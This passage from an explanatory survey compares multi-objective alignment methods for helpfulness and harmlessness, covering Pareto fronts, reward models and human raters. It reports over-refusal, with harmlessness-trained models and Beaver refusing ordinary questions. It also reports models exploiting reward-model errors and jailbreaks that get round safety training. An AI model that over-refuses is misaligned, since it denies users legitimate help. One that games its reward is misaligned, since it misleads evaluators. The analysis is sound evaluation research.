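| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.33 |
| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.56 |
| RiC | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.19 |

MAESTRO's hypervolume exceeds that of Bone Soups by about ten standard errors, so random variation between seeds is very unlikely to explain the difference. MAESTRO also has the highest average score and the highest worst-case score across preferences, which is what its training aims for.

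The last column is calculated here from two figures in the paper, the worst-served score and the gap between worst and best. Bone Soups, Rewarded Soups and RiC each score higher at some preference vector than MAESTRO does at any. For example, at Bone Soups' best preference vector, its users get a weighted score of 2.41, while MAESTRO's users with the same weights get at most 1.92. MAESTRO's point there cannot dominate Bone Soups' point, because a dominating point would have at least as high a weighted score.

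Lee and colleagues write that MAESTRO dominates RiC and Panacea across the range of preferences. The figures are consistent with this for Panacea but contradict it for RiC at one or more preference vectors. MAESTRO's front could still dominate RiC's as a set of points, but only if MAESTRO produced its best responses for those preferences when given different ones. More probably, the two fronts are incomparable, with MAESTRO far better for most preferences and RiC somewhat better for users who care almost entirely about one objective. MAESTRO and the soups are probably incomparable too, because Rewarded Soups returns the specialist for an objective when that objective has all the weight, and a single model that serves all preferences will struggle to match it.

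The five-seed tables omit MORLHF. Lee and colleagues compare it with MAESTRO only on plots, where they judge that MAESTRO matches or exceeds it.

### When the objectives barely conflict

Lee and colleagues also trained models to summarise online posts, with summary quality and faithfulness as the objectives. MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.478 ± 0.111 and Bone Soups' was 1.470 ± 0.026. The difference of 0.008 is less than a fifth of its standard error, so the experiment does not establish which method has the higher hypervolume. Lee and colleagues nevertheless count this among the three objective pairs on which MAESTRO's is highest.

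Different methods come first on other measures. Panacea has the highest average preference-weighted score, despite having the lowest hypervolume. Bone Soups has the highest score on the worst-served preference, and RiC has the smallest gap between the best-served and worst-served preferences. A small gap is not necessarily good, since a model that ignores the preference weights can also have one.

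On this task, the two reward models agree on which of two responses is better nearly as often as chance, so one response can easily be good on both. This makes the Pareto front short, and many of a steerable method's points are dominated by its other points. When Lee and colleagues used a different summary reward model, MAESTRO gave almost the same responses at all eleven preference vectors, and even MORLHF's separate models spread out only slightly.

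A collapsed Pareto front is acceptable if there is no real trade-off between objectives, because one good model can then serve everybody. But a task without a trade-off provides little evidence about whether a method can be steered. Researchers can check for a trade-off before training by measuring how often the reward models disagree about the initial model's responses.

### Why hypervolumes do not carry over between papers

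For each objective, Lee and colleagues take the worst score that any method gets at any preference vector and set the reference point a tenth of the range of scores below it. The reference point is then worse than every point, as hypervolume requires, but it depends on which methods are compared.

This can change the ranking of two methods whose scores have not changed. In the earlier example, A has the points (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1), and B has (3.5, 3.5). The worst score on each objective is 1 and the range is 3, so the reference point is (0.7, 0.7). A's hypervolume is 5.89 and B's is 7.84. Adding a third method at (−2, −2), which both A and B strictly dominate, moves the reference point to (−2.6, −2.6). A's hypervolume is then 38.56 and B's is 37.21. A researcher could therefore put A ahead of B by including a bad enough baseline.

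A hypervolume of 10.59 in one paper is therefore not comparable with 10.22 in another. The ranking of the methods is more informative, but it also varies between papers. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a steerable method called MOC on prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC had a hypervolume of 10.22, RiC 9.26, MORLHF 9.05 and Rewarded Soups 8.91. RiC scored higher than Rewarded Soups here but far lower on BeaverTails. The two papers used different prompts and training settings, and either difference could explain the reversal. Chance could also explain it, because the gap between RiC and Rewarded Soups is small and He and colleagues give single values without error bars.

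He and colleagues also evaluated MORLHF at five preference vectors and the other methods at eleven. Adding points to a front can raise its hypervolume but never lower it, and when scores are noisy, extra points also inflate the estimate, so the comparison disadvantages MORLHF.

MORLHF should be very hard to beat because it trains a separate model for each preference vector. If training found the true optimum, no model of the same kind could get a higher weighted score at those weights. When a single steerable model matches or exceeds MORLHF, the separate runs probably did not reach their optimum. Lee and colleagues call MORLHF an oracle "in ideal settings", but in practice it is better to treat it as one more baseline.

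### Training and scoring with the same reward models

Suppose a reward model gives a response the score r = q + e, where q is the quality that people would see in it and e is the reward model's error. Training can raise r either by raising q or by finding responses with large e. When the same reward model is used to compare methods A and B, the measured gap is the gap in q plus the gap in e.

A reward model's errors can favour the apparent winner, because the method that optimises the reward most effectively may also exploit those errors most. For example, people might rate method A's harmlessness at 60 and method B's at 65, while the reward model overrates A by 15 points and B by 5. The experiment would then score A at 75 and B at 70, reversing the human ranking.

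In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce GAPO, a method that computes a separate direction of improvement for each objective, rescales these directions and combines them into an update that should improve every objective at once. They trained Mistral-7B with one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm, then used the same two models for evaluation, which they defend as "ensuring consistency and comparability across evaluation phases."

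This defence has some merit, because GAPO is an optimisation algorithm and the fairest test of an optimiser is whether it reaches higher values of its objectives. Scores from a different model would also depend on the quality of the reward models used in training. But the results then support only a claim about optimisation. Concluding that GAPO makes models more helpful and less harmful requires assuming that it exploits the reward models' errors no more than its rivals do.

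GAPO does well on the optimisation question. On 8,210 test prompts, it scored 7.5 for helpfulness and 7.9 for harmlessness, so it strictly dominates the three other methods that train for both objectives. The closest of them scored 7.3 and 5.9. A model trained for harmlessness alone scored 13.1 on harmlessness and −7.2 on helpfulness, because it refused most prompts. GAPO doesn't dominate that model because GAPO scores lower on harmlessness, as any other method would against one that refuses everything.

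Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare responses, using 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. Two variants of GAPO had nearly equal average reward-model scores on HH-RLHF prompts, 11.19 and 11.23, but the variant that scored 11.19 did clearly better in GPT-4o's comparisons. Both prompt sets are small, and a win rate on 83 prompts can have a standard error of more than five percentage points. Still, the result suggests that scores from the training reward models can fail to reflect differences that appear with another judge.

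### Scoring the same responses with new reward models

Scoring responses with a held-out reward model, one not used in training, is a partial remedy. Training could not exploit that model's errors, so a method that gained only by exploiting the original reward model should lose its advantage. Lee and colleagues ran this check for harmlessness and helpfulness, rescoring the same responses from every method with a different reward model for each objective.

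MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. RiC collapsed on both, with a front well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to RiC learning to reproduce particular scores from particular reward models, which makes it depend on those models more than a method that only tries to raise the scores. They present the new fronts as a plot, without hypervolumes or error bars, so the check is better evidence for the order of the methods than for the size of MAESTRO's lead.

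The new scores also showed that the original harmlessness model rewarded refusals of innocent questions, such as the one about yogurt. Under the held-out models, every method's front on HH-RLHF got worse on both objectives in the half that puts most weight on harmlessness. A user who asked for a very harmless assistant would have received one that was less helpful and, according to the held-out models, also less harmless. In the original scores, those settings had looked like one end of an ordinary trade-off.

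Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because, they argue, its prompts really are harmful and refusing them is correct. That is doubtful for some prompts, such as the question about animals to hunt for fun, which comes from BeaverTails and hardly calls for a refusal. If refusal counts as correct for nearly every prompt, the test cannot detect over-refusal, the problem found with the held-out models on the other dataset.

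Held-out reward models can also share the errors of the reward model used in training. Most reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, sometimes from the same datasets, so two of them may both favour long answers or apologetic refusals. Disagreement between two reward models shows that at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, especially if they were built in similar ways.

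In another experiment, Lee and colleagues took the model trained for harmlessness and helpfulness and prompted it for humour and helpfulness instead. It covered most of a front four to five times as wide as the one the starting model produced from the same prompts. The humour classifier had played no part in the trained model's training, so the model cannot have learned to exploit it. The result is good evidence that the model had learned to follow stated weights.

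### Reward models and a model grader side by side

In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the same methods with reward models and with a model grader, DeepSeek-V3.2, which rated 500 responses per method from 0 to 10. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), allows a temporary loss on one objective during training if the other objectives gain enough from it.

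| Method | Helpfulness, reward model | Harmlessness, reward model | Helpfulness, grader | Harmlessness, grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | 1.93 | 0.18 | 5.71 | 9.28 |
| GAPO | 1.72 | −0.33 | 5.18 | 8.87 |
| RiC | 1.42 | −0.10 | 4.41 | 8.56 |
| Rewarded Soups | −0.68 | −0.09 | 4.03 | 8.33 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.91 | −1.23 | 5.79 | 8.47 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.35 | 1.12 | 3.57 | 8.71 |

(The paper's labels for the last two models appear to be the wrong way round, so the table names them by how they score.)

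PLC strictly dominates GAPO, RiC and Rewarded Soups under both kinds of score, and does so again in a second experiment with a one-billion-parameter model. On the grader's ratings of the larger model, PLC leads GAPO by about four standard errors for helpfulness and three and a half for harmlessness, so the lead is statistically significant on each objective separately. These standard errors account for variation between prompts, but not for variation between training runs or any bias in the grader.

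The two kinds of score give different results for the models trained for a single objective. According to the reward models, PLC dominates the helpfulness model, though by only 0.02 points on helpfulness, and is incomparable with the harmlessness model. According to the grader, PLC dominates the harmlessness model and is incomparable with the helpfulness model. The harmlessness model has by far the highest score from the reward model it trained on, but the grader rates it less harmless than PLC and GAPO, as one would expect if it had partly learned to exploit its reward model.

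Six methods make 15 pairs. The reward-model scores and the grader's scores give the same relation in seven of these. In three of the seven, PLC dominates another multi-objective method, and in the other four the two methods are incomparable. In the remaining eight pairs, one kind of score shows dominance and the other shows incomparability. Changing the scorer therefore never reversed a dominance relation in these experiments, but it often determined whether there was one.

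The two single-objective models also allow a coin-toss baseline. Choosing between them with a fair coin for each prompt would give average reward-model scores of 0.78 for helpfulness and −0.06 for harmlessness, which strictly dominates Rewarded Soups. On the grader's ratings, the coin toss would score 4.68 and 8.59, which again dominates Rewarded Soups and, very narrowly, RiC. PLC strictly dominates the coin toss under both kinds of score, but GAPO does so only on the grader's ratings. GAPO's reward-model scores are higher than the coin toss's for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness, so the two are incomparable on those scores. Tan and colleagues don't include this baseline, although it needs no further training once the single-objective models exist.

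### A dominance claim and a failed reproduction

With PaLM 2 models of two sizes, Gupta and colleagues found that MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, RiC and a prompt-based reinforcement learning method. It did not dominate the front of ODPO Soups, a fourth baseline that they made by averaging specialist models trained with the same pairwise technique, because ODPO Soups had the highest score on each separate objective. They prefer MO-ODPO because it handles the middle of the range better, which is reasonable, but neither front dominates the other. The abstract's claim that MO-ODPO "Pareto-dominates existing baselines" is therefore a little stronger than these results.

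Li and colleagues describe the Pareto front of P-GAPO, the version of GAPO that takes a preference vector, as better than MORLHF's. P-GAPO did better when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, but MORLHF was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8.

Because models can exploit the rewards they train on, Gupta and colleagues also had a separate model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, grade 1,000 responses. To win on a prompt, MO-ODPO had to be better on one quality and at least tie on the other, which amounts to Pareto dominance on a single prompt. The verdict also had to be the same with the responses in either order. MO-ODPO won more often than every baseline, by 3 to 15%.

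Lee and colleagues then tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B. They had no runnable code, so they wrote their own version and tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and distributions of training weights. The front stayed collapsed, with nearly the same scores for all weights. Training for up to four epochs (passes through the data) moved the front slightly outwards but did not spread it out.

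Lee and colleagues do not blame the method. MO-ODPO learns only which of two responses has the higher weighted score. If one response is better on both objectives, it has the higher score for every preference vector, so the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair. The starting model must therefore already produce pairs in which each response is better on a different objective. Lee and colleagues note that the original experiments used a larger model, trained it for longer and updated all of its parameters, whereas they trained only a small set of added parameters.

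Size is probably not the main factor, since Gupta and colleagues also got a well-spread front with the smaller of their two PaLM models. Both models had already been trained to follow instructions, which would make it easier for them to respond to weights in a prompt. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing one factor at a time. The original result holds for PaLM 2 and the failure holds for LLaMA-2-7B with light fine-tuning, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that one method dominates another.

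### Tuning and training cost

Authors usually know their own method better than the baselines, and better settings alone can produce dominance. PLC has a parameter that controls how sharply it decides whether to tolerate a loss. In a test on humour and helpfulness, a value of 0.05 gave scores of 1.69 and 0.83, while 0.5 gave 1.15 and 0.51. The first setting strictly dominates the second, by margins as large as many of those between rival methods. (Oddly, 0.5 is the value that Tan and colleagues list among their training settings.)

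Baselines can be just as sensitive to their settings. Lee and colleagues found that the front of Bone Soups collapsed when they set its mixing parameter to 0.6, as its developers recommended, so they used 0.7. They also left out a final adjustment step because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. Both decisions seem fair, but the baseline in the table is therefore not quite the published method. For MO-ODPO and Panacea, they chose the settings on data separate from the final comparison prompts, which prevents a setting that scored well by chance from looking better than it is.

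Giving every method identical settings does not guarantee a fair comparison either. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is an example. With β as its strength, a helpfulness specialist maximises

r(helpfulness) − β × distance,

while a shared model that ignored the weights in its prompt would, with weights averaging one half, maximise

½ r(helpfulness) + ½ r(harmlessness) − β × distance.

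Relative to each reward, the penalty is twice as heavy for the shared model. For a steerable model that only partly follows its weights, the penalty falls in between. Lee and colleagues found that reducing the penalty improved MAESTRO's fronts, but those runs also allowed more total movement, which may explain part of the gain. Their main comparison with the soups used the same penalty for all methods, which if anything put MAESTRO at a disadvantage.

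A more convincing approach is to vary an important setting for both methods and see whether their ranking changes. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. Both Pareto fronts moved, but MAESTRO's was better each time.

Training compute also matters, because a method that gets more of it may win on that alone. Gupta and colleagues gave the methods roughly equal budgets, training MO-ODPO for two epochs and each of the two specialists in a soup for one. Lee and colleagues did not equalise the budgets, but their own method, MAESTRO, used only about half of the 19 to 20 GPU hours that the soups, Panacea and RiC each took. These figures leave out the runs used to find good settings, which can easily take more compute than the final run.

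## Comparisons judged by people

Reward models learn to predict which of two responses people prefer, so the obvious way to check them is to ask people. But collecting human choices is expensive, and what those choices measure depends on who is choosing and what instructions they get.

### From choices to scores

A rater usually sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one on a single objective. To turn many such choices into a score for each model, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each language model i a score θᵢ and assumes that

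P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where σ is the function used to train reward models. Researchers pick the scores that make the observed choices most likely, with a separate fit for each objective.

Elo scores, which come from chess, put the same model in different units. If i leads j by Δ Elo points, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one unit of θ is about 174 Elo points.

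This conversion gives a rough test for exploited reward models. If model A beats model B by one unit on a reward model, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, its lead is 70 Elo points instead of 174, and much of the measured gap is probably reward-model error. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that their reward models predicted crowdworkers' choices well on ordinary responses but became unreliable once training had pushed the scores much higher.

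Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, since adding 500 points to every model's score leaves the predicted win rates unchanged. These differences may not carry over to another experiment. In Bai, Jones and colleagues' study, the gaps between models were smaller than in a similar study a few months earlier. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models sampled their responses, but the crowdworkers had also changed, and may have come to expect more after talking to better models.

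A model's score also depends on which other models are in the experiment. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 50% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. If the experiment includes only A and B, A scores higher. If it includes all three and compares each pair equally often, B scores higher, because B wins 60% of its comparisons and A wins 55%. The Bradley-Terry model rules out this pattern of preferences, but real raters can produce it. Adding a third model can therefore create or remove dominance between the first two.

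Like a mean win rate, an Elo score does not reflect how much better the winning answer is. If a model gives a slightly safer answer than its rival to nine prompts in ten and a disastrous answer to the tenth, it still leads by 382 Elo points on harmlessness.

### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI replaces human labels of harm with a model's judgements. First, a model trained only for helpfulness answers harmful prompts, criticises its own answers using one of 16 written principles, and revises them. Developers fine-tune a new model on the revisions. Next, a language model picks the less harmful of two responses according to one of the principles. The developers combine about 183,000 of these choices with about 135,000 human choices on helpfulness to train a reward model, which they use for reinforcement learning.

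Bai and colleagues presented constitutional AI as a Pareto improvement on reinforcement learning from human feedback. They plotted harmlessness against helpfulness at successive checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) and concluded that constitutional models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The scores came from crowdworkers, who wrote the user's side of a conversation and chose between two models' replies at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 checkpoints.

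This claim applies to levels of helpfulness that both methods reach. Bai and colleagues write that the gain in harmlessness came "without a great cost to their helpfulness", which suggests some loss of helpfulness. A model trained only for helpfulness could therefore remain undominated at the high-helpfulness end of the front. The two constitutional variants also look incomparable, because the one whose feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

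The plot leaves out error bars for clarity, although another figure in the paper has them. We can estimate their size by assuming that the comparisons were spread evenly and the opponents were evenly matched. Each checkpoint then took part in about 860 comparisons for helpfulness and 680 for harmlessness, which gives standard errors of about 12 and 13 Elo points. The difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 17 to 19 points. The true figures are probably higher, because choices within one conversation are related. A gap of 20 points between two checkpoints could easily be noise. A gap along the whole curve would be harder to attribute to noise, but checkpoints from one training run are not independent evidence, because they share that run's random variation.

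The treatment of evasive answers in these tests is a more serious difficulty. Bai and colleagues told the raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The earlier raters, whose choices were used to train the human-feedback baseline, did not have this instruction and often preferred evasive responses. The test raters therefore penalised the baseline for behaviour it had been trained to produce.

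An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose two models give equally harmless responses to 100 harmful prompts, but on 40 of them the baseline refuses without explanation while the constitutional model explains why it won't help. If raters judge only harm and choose at random between equally harmless responses, each model wins half the time. If they favour explanations, the constitutional model wins those 40 comparisons and half of the other 60, which gives it a 70% win rate and a lead of 147 Elo points.

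Bai and colleagues acknowledge the effect. They suspect that the baseline's harmlessness score fell late in training because the baseline was becoming more evasive. They also trained a model to predict people's ratings of harm on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 prompts. The results support their explanation, since the baseline kept getting less harmful on this measure during training, as the constitutional models did.

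The constitutional models also began reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on revised answers, while the baseline began from a pretrained model. The raters in the final tests came from a different company than the workers who had supplied the baseline's training data. The experiment is good evidence that the whole constitutional procedure produced models that these raters liked better, but much weaker evidence that a model's labels of harm are better than human ones. To test that, researchers would need to collect new human labels under the new instructions and train a baseline on them.

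*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which deals with models that handle both images and text, defines the objectives differently. It tells raters to ignore safety when they score helpfulness, and to give a simple refusal 0 out of 3. A model that correctly refuses more harmful requests therefore loses points for helpfulness, which makes it hard for a safer model to dominate. Dominance is easier to achieve under the Constitutional AI rule, because a thoughtful explanation can gain points on both objectives. Both rules are reasonable, but they could easily lead to opposite conclusions about whether one model dominates another.

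Later work supports the method more than it supports the Pareto claim. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that large models could learn to be harmless assistants from a single general principle, though detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) tried a version of the procedure on the much smaller Llama 3-8B. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%, but the average score on a conversation benchmark also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, so neither the new model nor the original Pareto-dominated the other. Some of the new model's responses also ended in endlessly repeated pleasantries, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revised answers used for training. The study had no baseline trained on human feedback, so it does not test the original comparison.

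### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers marked each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm, and then ranked responses to the same prompt once for each objective. The researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm on these judgements.

The language model then learns to maximise its average reward R while keeping its average cost C below a limit. To do this, it maximises R − λC, and the algorithm raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when it is below. Three rounds of this, starting from Alpaca-7B, produced Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training set.

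People and GPT-4 both compared the models. These are Beaver-v3's gains over Alpaca-7B, with the win rates that they imply:

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 Elo (89%) | +245 Elo (80%) |
| Harmlessness | +238 Elo (80%) | +268 Elo (82%) |

Beaver-v3 strictly dominates Alpaca-7B on both sets of scores. The two kinds of judge agree closely about harmlessness, but the gain in helpfulness is 119 points larger according to people. The crowdworkers also labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

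Dai and colleagues do not report how many comparisons they collected, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain gains this large. Even 300 direct comparisons would give a standard error of only about 25 Elo points at an 80% win rate. The agreement with GPT-4 provides limited support, because GPT-4's harmlessness score partly measures helpfulness. When judging harmlessness, GPT-4 was instructed to favour responses that follow the user's instructions and to expect safe responses to add helpful information.

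Alpaca-7B was also easy to beat, since about half of its answers to these prompts were harmful. Dai and colleagues then compared Safe RLHF with a rival method by training models with seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low values improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate values of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. Only GPT-4 judged this comparison. The result is slightly puzzling, because under ideal training, fixing λ at the value Safe RLHF converges to should produce much the same model. The advantage must come from adjusting λ during imperfect training, or from the gaps between the seven values.

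The most damaging later finding, reported in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), is that Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 often refuse ordinary questions. For example, Beaver-v2 declined to name some cool music from the 1920s, citing copyright, though Beaver-v3 answered. Dai and colleagues drew their test prompts from the 14 harm categories, public datasets and their own attacks on the models, so their helpfulness score could easily miss such refusals. The human ratings support dominance on those prompts, but Alpaca-7B might be more helpful on everyday questions.

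*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its safety limit. The limit applies to the average cost, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) reports harmlessness comparable to Beaver's while preserving helpfulness, using only supervised learning on 30,000 examples.

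The 2023 ratings still influence comparisons between newer methods. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) used the Beaver reward and cost models both to train its models and to score them, with GPT-4 as a second judge. Chen and colleagues reused the project's scorers and grading instructions in 2026, with GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-4. Such results reflect human judgements only indirectly, through reward models that can score newer models' responses inaccurately.

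### Finding the front from arena votes

Public arenas collect human choices on a much larger scale. A user writes a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for one. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren ask how many votes it takes to find the Pareto front of a set of models, and how best to allocate them.

For each objective, their method uses a model's Borda score, which is its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, instead of estimating its Bradley-Terry score. If A has a higher Bradley-Terry score than B, it has a better chance than B against each of the other models, and it beats B more than half the time, so its Borda score is also higher. The two scores therefore give the same order on each objective and the same Pareto front. Borda scores are also easy to estimate, because the probability that a model wins a vote against a random opponent is its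 Borda score.

The algorithm then works in phases:

1. Collect the same number of votes for every undecided model on every objective, each against a random opponent.
2. Estimate how clearly each undecided model is on or off the front. For a dominated model, take the smallest of its deficits against a model that dominates it, and use the dominating model for which this figure is largest.
3. If the clearest case exceeds a threshold based on the possible error, settle that model's status and stop collecting votes for it. Recalculate, and repeat until no case is clear enough.
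4. Start the next phase with about four times as many votes per model, which halves the error.

Settled models stay in the pool of opponents. Removing them would change the average opponent during the experiment, so early votes would measure something different from later ones.

With K models, d objectives and a gap of Δ between scores, the number of votes needed grows roughly as dK/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples it. In a simulation with 64 models and ten objectives, reducing the gap from 1 to 0.5 raised the average number of votes from 4.5 million to 18.4 million.

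Shan, Ai and Ren also prove that no method with the same guarantee can do much better in the worst case. If one model beats all the others by Δ on every objective, any other model would join the front if it were raised far enough on any one objective. A reliable method must rule out all d(K − 1) of these possibilities, and each takes on the order of 1/Δ² votes.

They tested the method on Arena-140K, a set of votes collected up to July 2025. Filtering left 73,135 votes on 35 models and five objectives: coding, mathematics, creative writing, instruction-following and general prompts. Three models were on the strict Pareto front: versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. If the five rankings were unrelated, about 21 or 22 of the 35 models would be on the front, so a model that does well on one kind of prompt evidently tends to do well on the others.

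The method recovered this front in all 100 trials, using 87 million votes on average, while three simpler methods needed 1.4 billion to 26 billion. These totals far exceed the number of votes users had cast because the researchers drew repeatedly from the logged votes, treating the log's win rates as the truth. The trials therefore show that the method can efficiently recover the front implied by the log, but not that this front is correct.

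There is good reason to doubt that it does. The closest decision depended on a gap of only 0.44 percentage points in average win rate. The log has about 840 votes per model on each objective, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points if the votes are spread evenly. Resampling the same votes cannot reduce that error.

How ties are treated can also change the front. The main analysis dropped votes for a tie or for "both bad", which made up 27.5% of the votes on the 35 models. When Shan, Ai and Ren counted each of these votes as half a win for each model, MiniMax-M1 joined the front. When they used a statistical model of ties, MiniMax-M1 joined and GPT-4o dropped out. The fronts for two other arena datasets, on web search and images, stayed the same under all three treatments. For safety, it would be a mistake to treat "tie" and "both bad" votes alike, because two excellent answers would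 then count the same as two dangerous ones.

The objectives here are also kinds of prompt rather than qualities of a response. A vote on a coding prompt records which answer the user liked better, for whatever reason, and a prompt tagged as both coding and mathematics counts only as coding. None of the five objectives measures harmlessness. Finding a front for helpfulness and harmlessness would require asking voters about each separately. That front would probably contain a larger share of the models, since these two objectives conflict.

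### How far to trust the raters

Human ratings are independent of the reward model's errors, but they may reflect the same preferences it was trained on. Dai and colleagues used their own crowdworkers in the evaluation. The 70 workers who labelled the training data had qualified by matching at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. If the evaluators came from the same group, anything their instructions overlooked would affect both training and evaluation. New raters with separately written instructions would provide a more independent check.

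Raters also often disagree. In Dai and colleagues' study, raters agreed on 69% of choices about helpfulness and 67% about safety, compared with 62% when giving one overall preference. If every rater independently picked the consensus answer with the same probability, 69% agreement would mean each did so about 81% of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers.

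Random mistakes shrink the gap between two models but do not reverse it, and more comparisons reduce their effect. Differences in taste between raters are harder to deal with. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data in Bai, Jones and colleagues' project. Suppose 20 raters compare A with B, and how often they prefer A has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across raters. Their average then has a standard error of at least 2.2 points as an estimate for the wider population, even if each rater makes thousands of choices. Significance tests should therefore group the data by rater as well as by prompt.

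Raters miss some harms. Bai, Jones and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered with one click. Raters are even less likely to catch a wrong drug dose or a subtle security flaw in a program. Other faults show up only across many conversations. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained constitutional models responded to most hostile prompts by telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A rater who reads that only once may find it kind.

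Finally, researchers often measure the two objectives on different prompts. Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers ask for help in one set of conversations and try to provoke harm in another. A model that refused every question about knives would do well in the second set and lose little in the first if few of those conversations were about cooking. Researchers can avoid this by having people rate every response on both objectives, as Dai and colleagues did, and by including many more everyday questions and innocent questions that sound dangerous than that study used.

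## Released models compared on safety and refusal benchmarks

Companies that release language models often claim that a new model is both safer and more useful than the last one. They usually support this claim with two test scores, one for resisting harmful requests and one for not refusing harmless ones.

Safety and refusal scores can show that one released model dominates another on those benchmarks, but they rarely show that one alignment method dominates another, because companies also change the model's size, training data and much else between releases.

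### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a training method for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) contrasts it with methods such as constitutional AI, in which developers use written rules to label training data but don't train the model on the rules themselves. The new method works like this:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
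2. Add the relevant safety rules to a set of prompts, and have a model reason about the rules and answer.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and the answers, so that it learns to recall the rules unprompted.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can read the rules.

OpenAI plotted o1, which it had trained this way, against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One axis was StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests combined with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The other was XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. OpenAI reported a Pareto improvement and wrote that the o1 models "advance the Pareto frontier", which they could do without dominating every rival.

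The plot compares whole models, and GPT-4o differs from o1 in more than its safety training. Most obviously, it doesn't reason before answering. To isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, OpenAI would have to compare o1 with an otherwise identical reasoning model that had ordinary safety training. The blogger Zvi adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people essentially designed the jailbreaks to work on models without this training, so attacks aimed at o1's reasoning might work better.

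Another problem is that the two axes use different kinds of prompts, with disguised requests in StrongREJECT and short, plain questions in XSTest. A model could do well on both by refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak and answering everything else, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Such a model would also explain how to build a weapon to anyone who asked plainly. OpenAI's published example suggests that o1 does better, because it decoded a scrambled message, identified the user's aim of hiding payments from the police, and refused. The two scores alone can't rule out the cruder strategy, but putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks would test for it.

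Researchers also score StrongREJECT in different ways. Its grading prompt asks whether the model refused, and how convincing and specific the answer was. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses only the refusal question to calculate its refusal rate. A model could therefore lose points for responding to a dangerous request with harmless general advice.

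### Safe-completions

OpenAI's next method encourages that kind of response. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that training a model to either comply or refuse makes it too sensitive to wording. They asked OpenAI's o3 twice for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the request began with "Tell me how to".

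Their method, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety s and another its helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

A response with a severe violation scores zero on safety, so it receives no reward however helpful it is. A refusal can still receive a high reward if it includes an explanation and offers safe alternatives.

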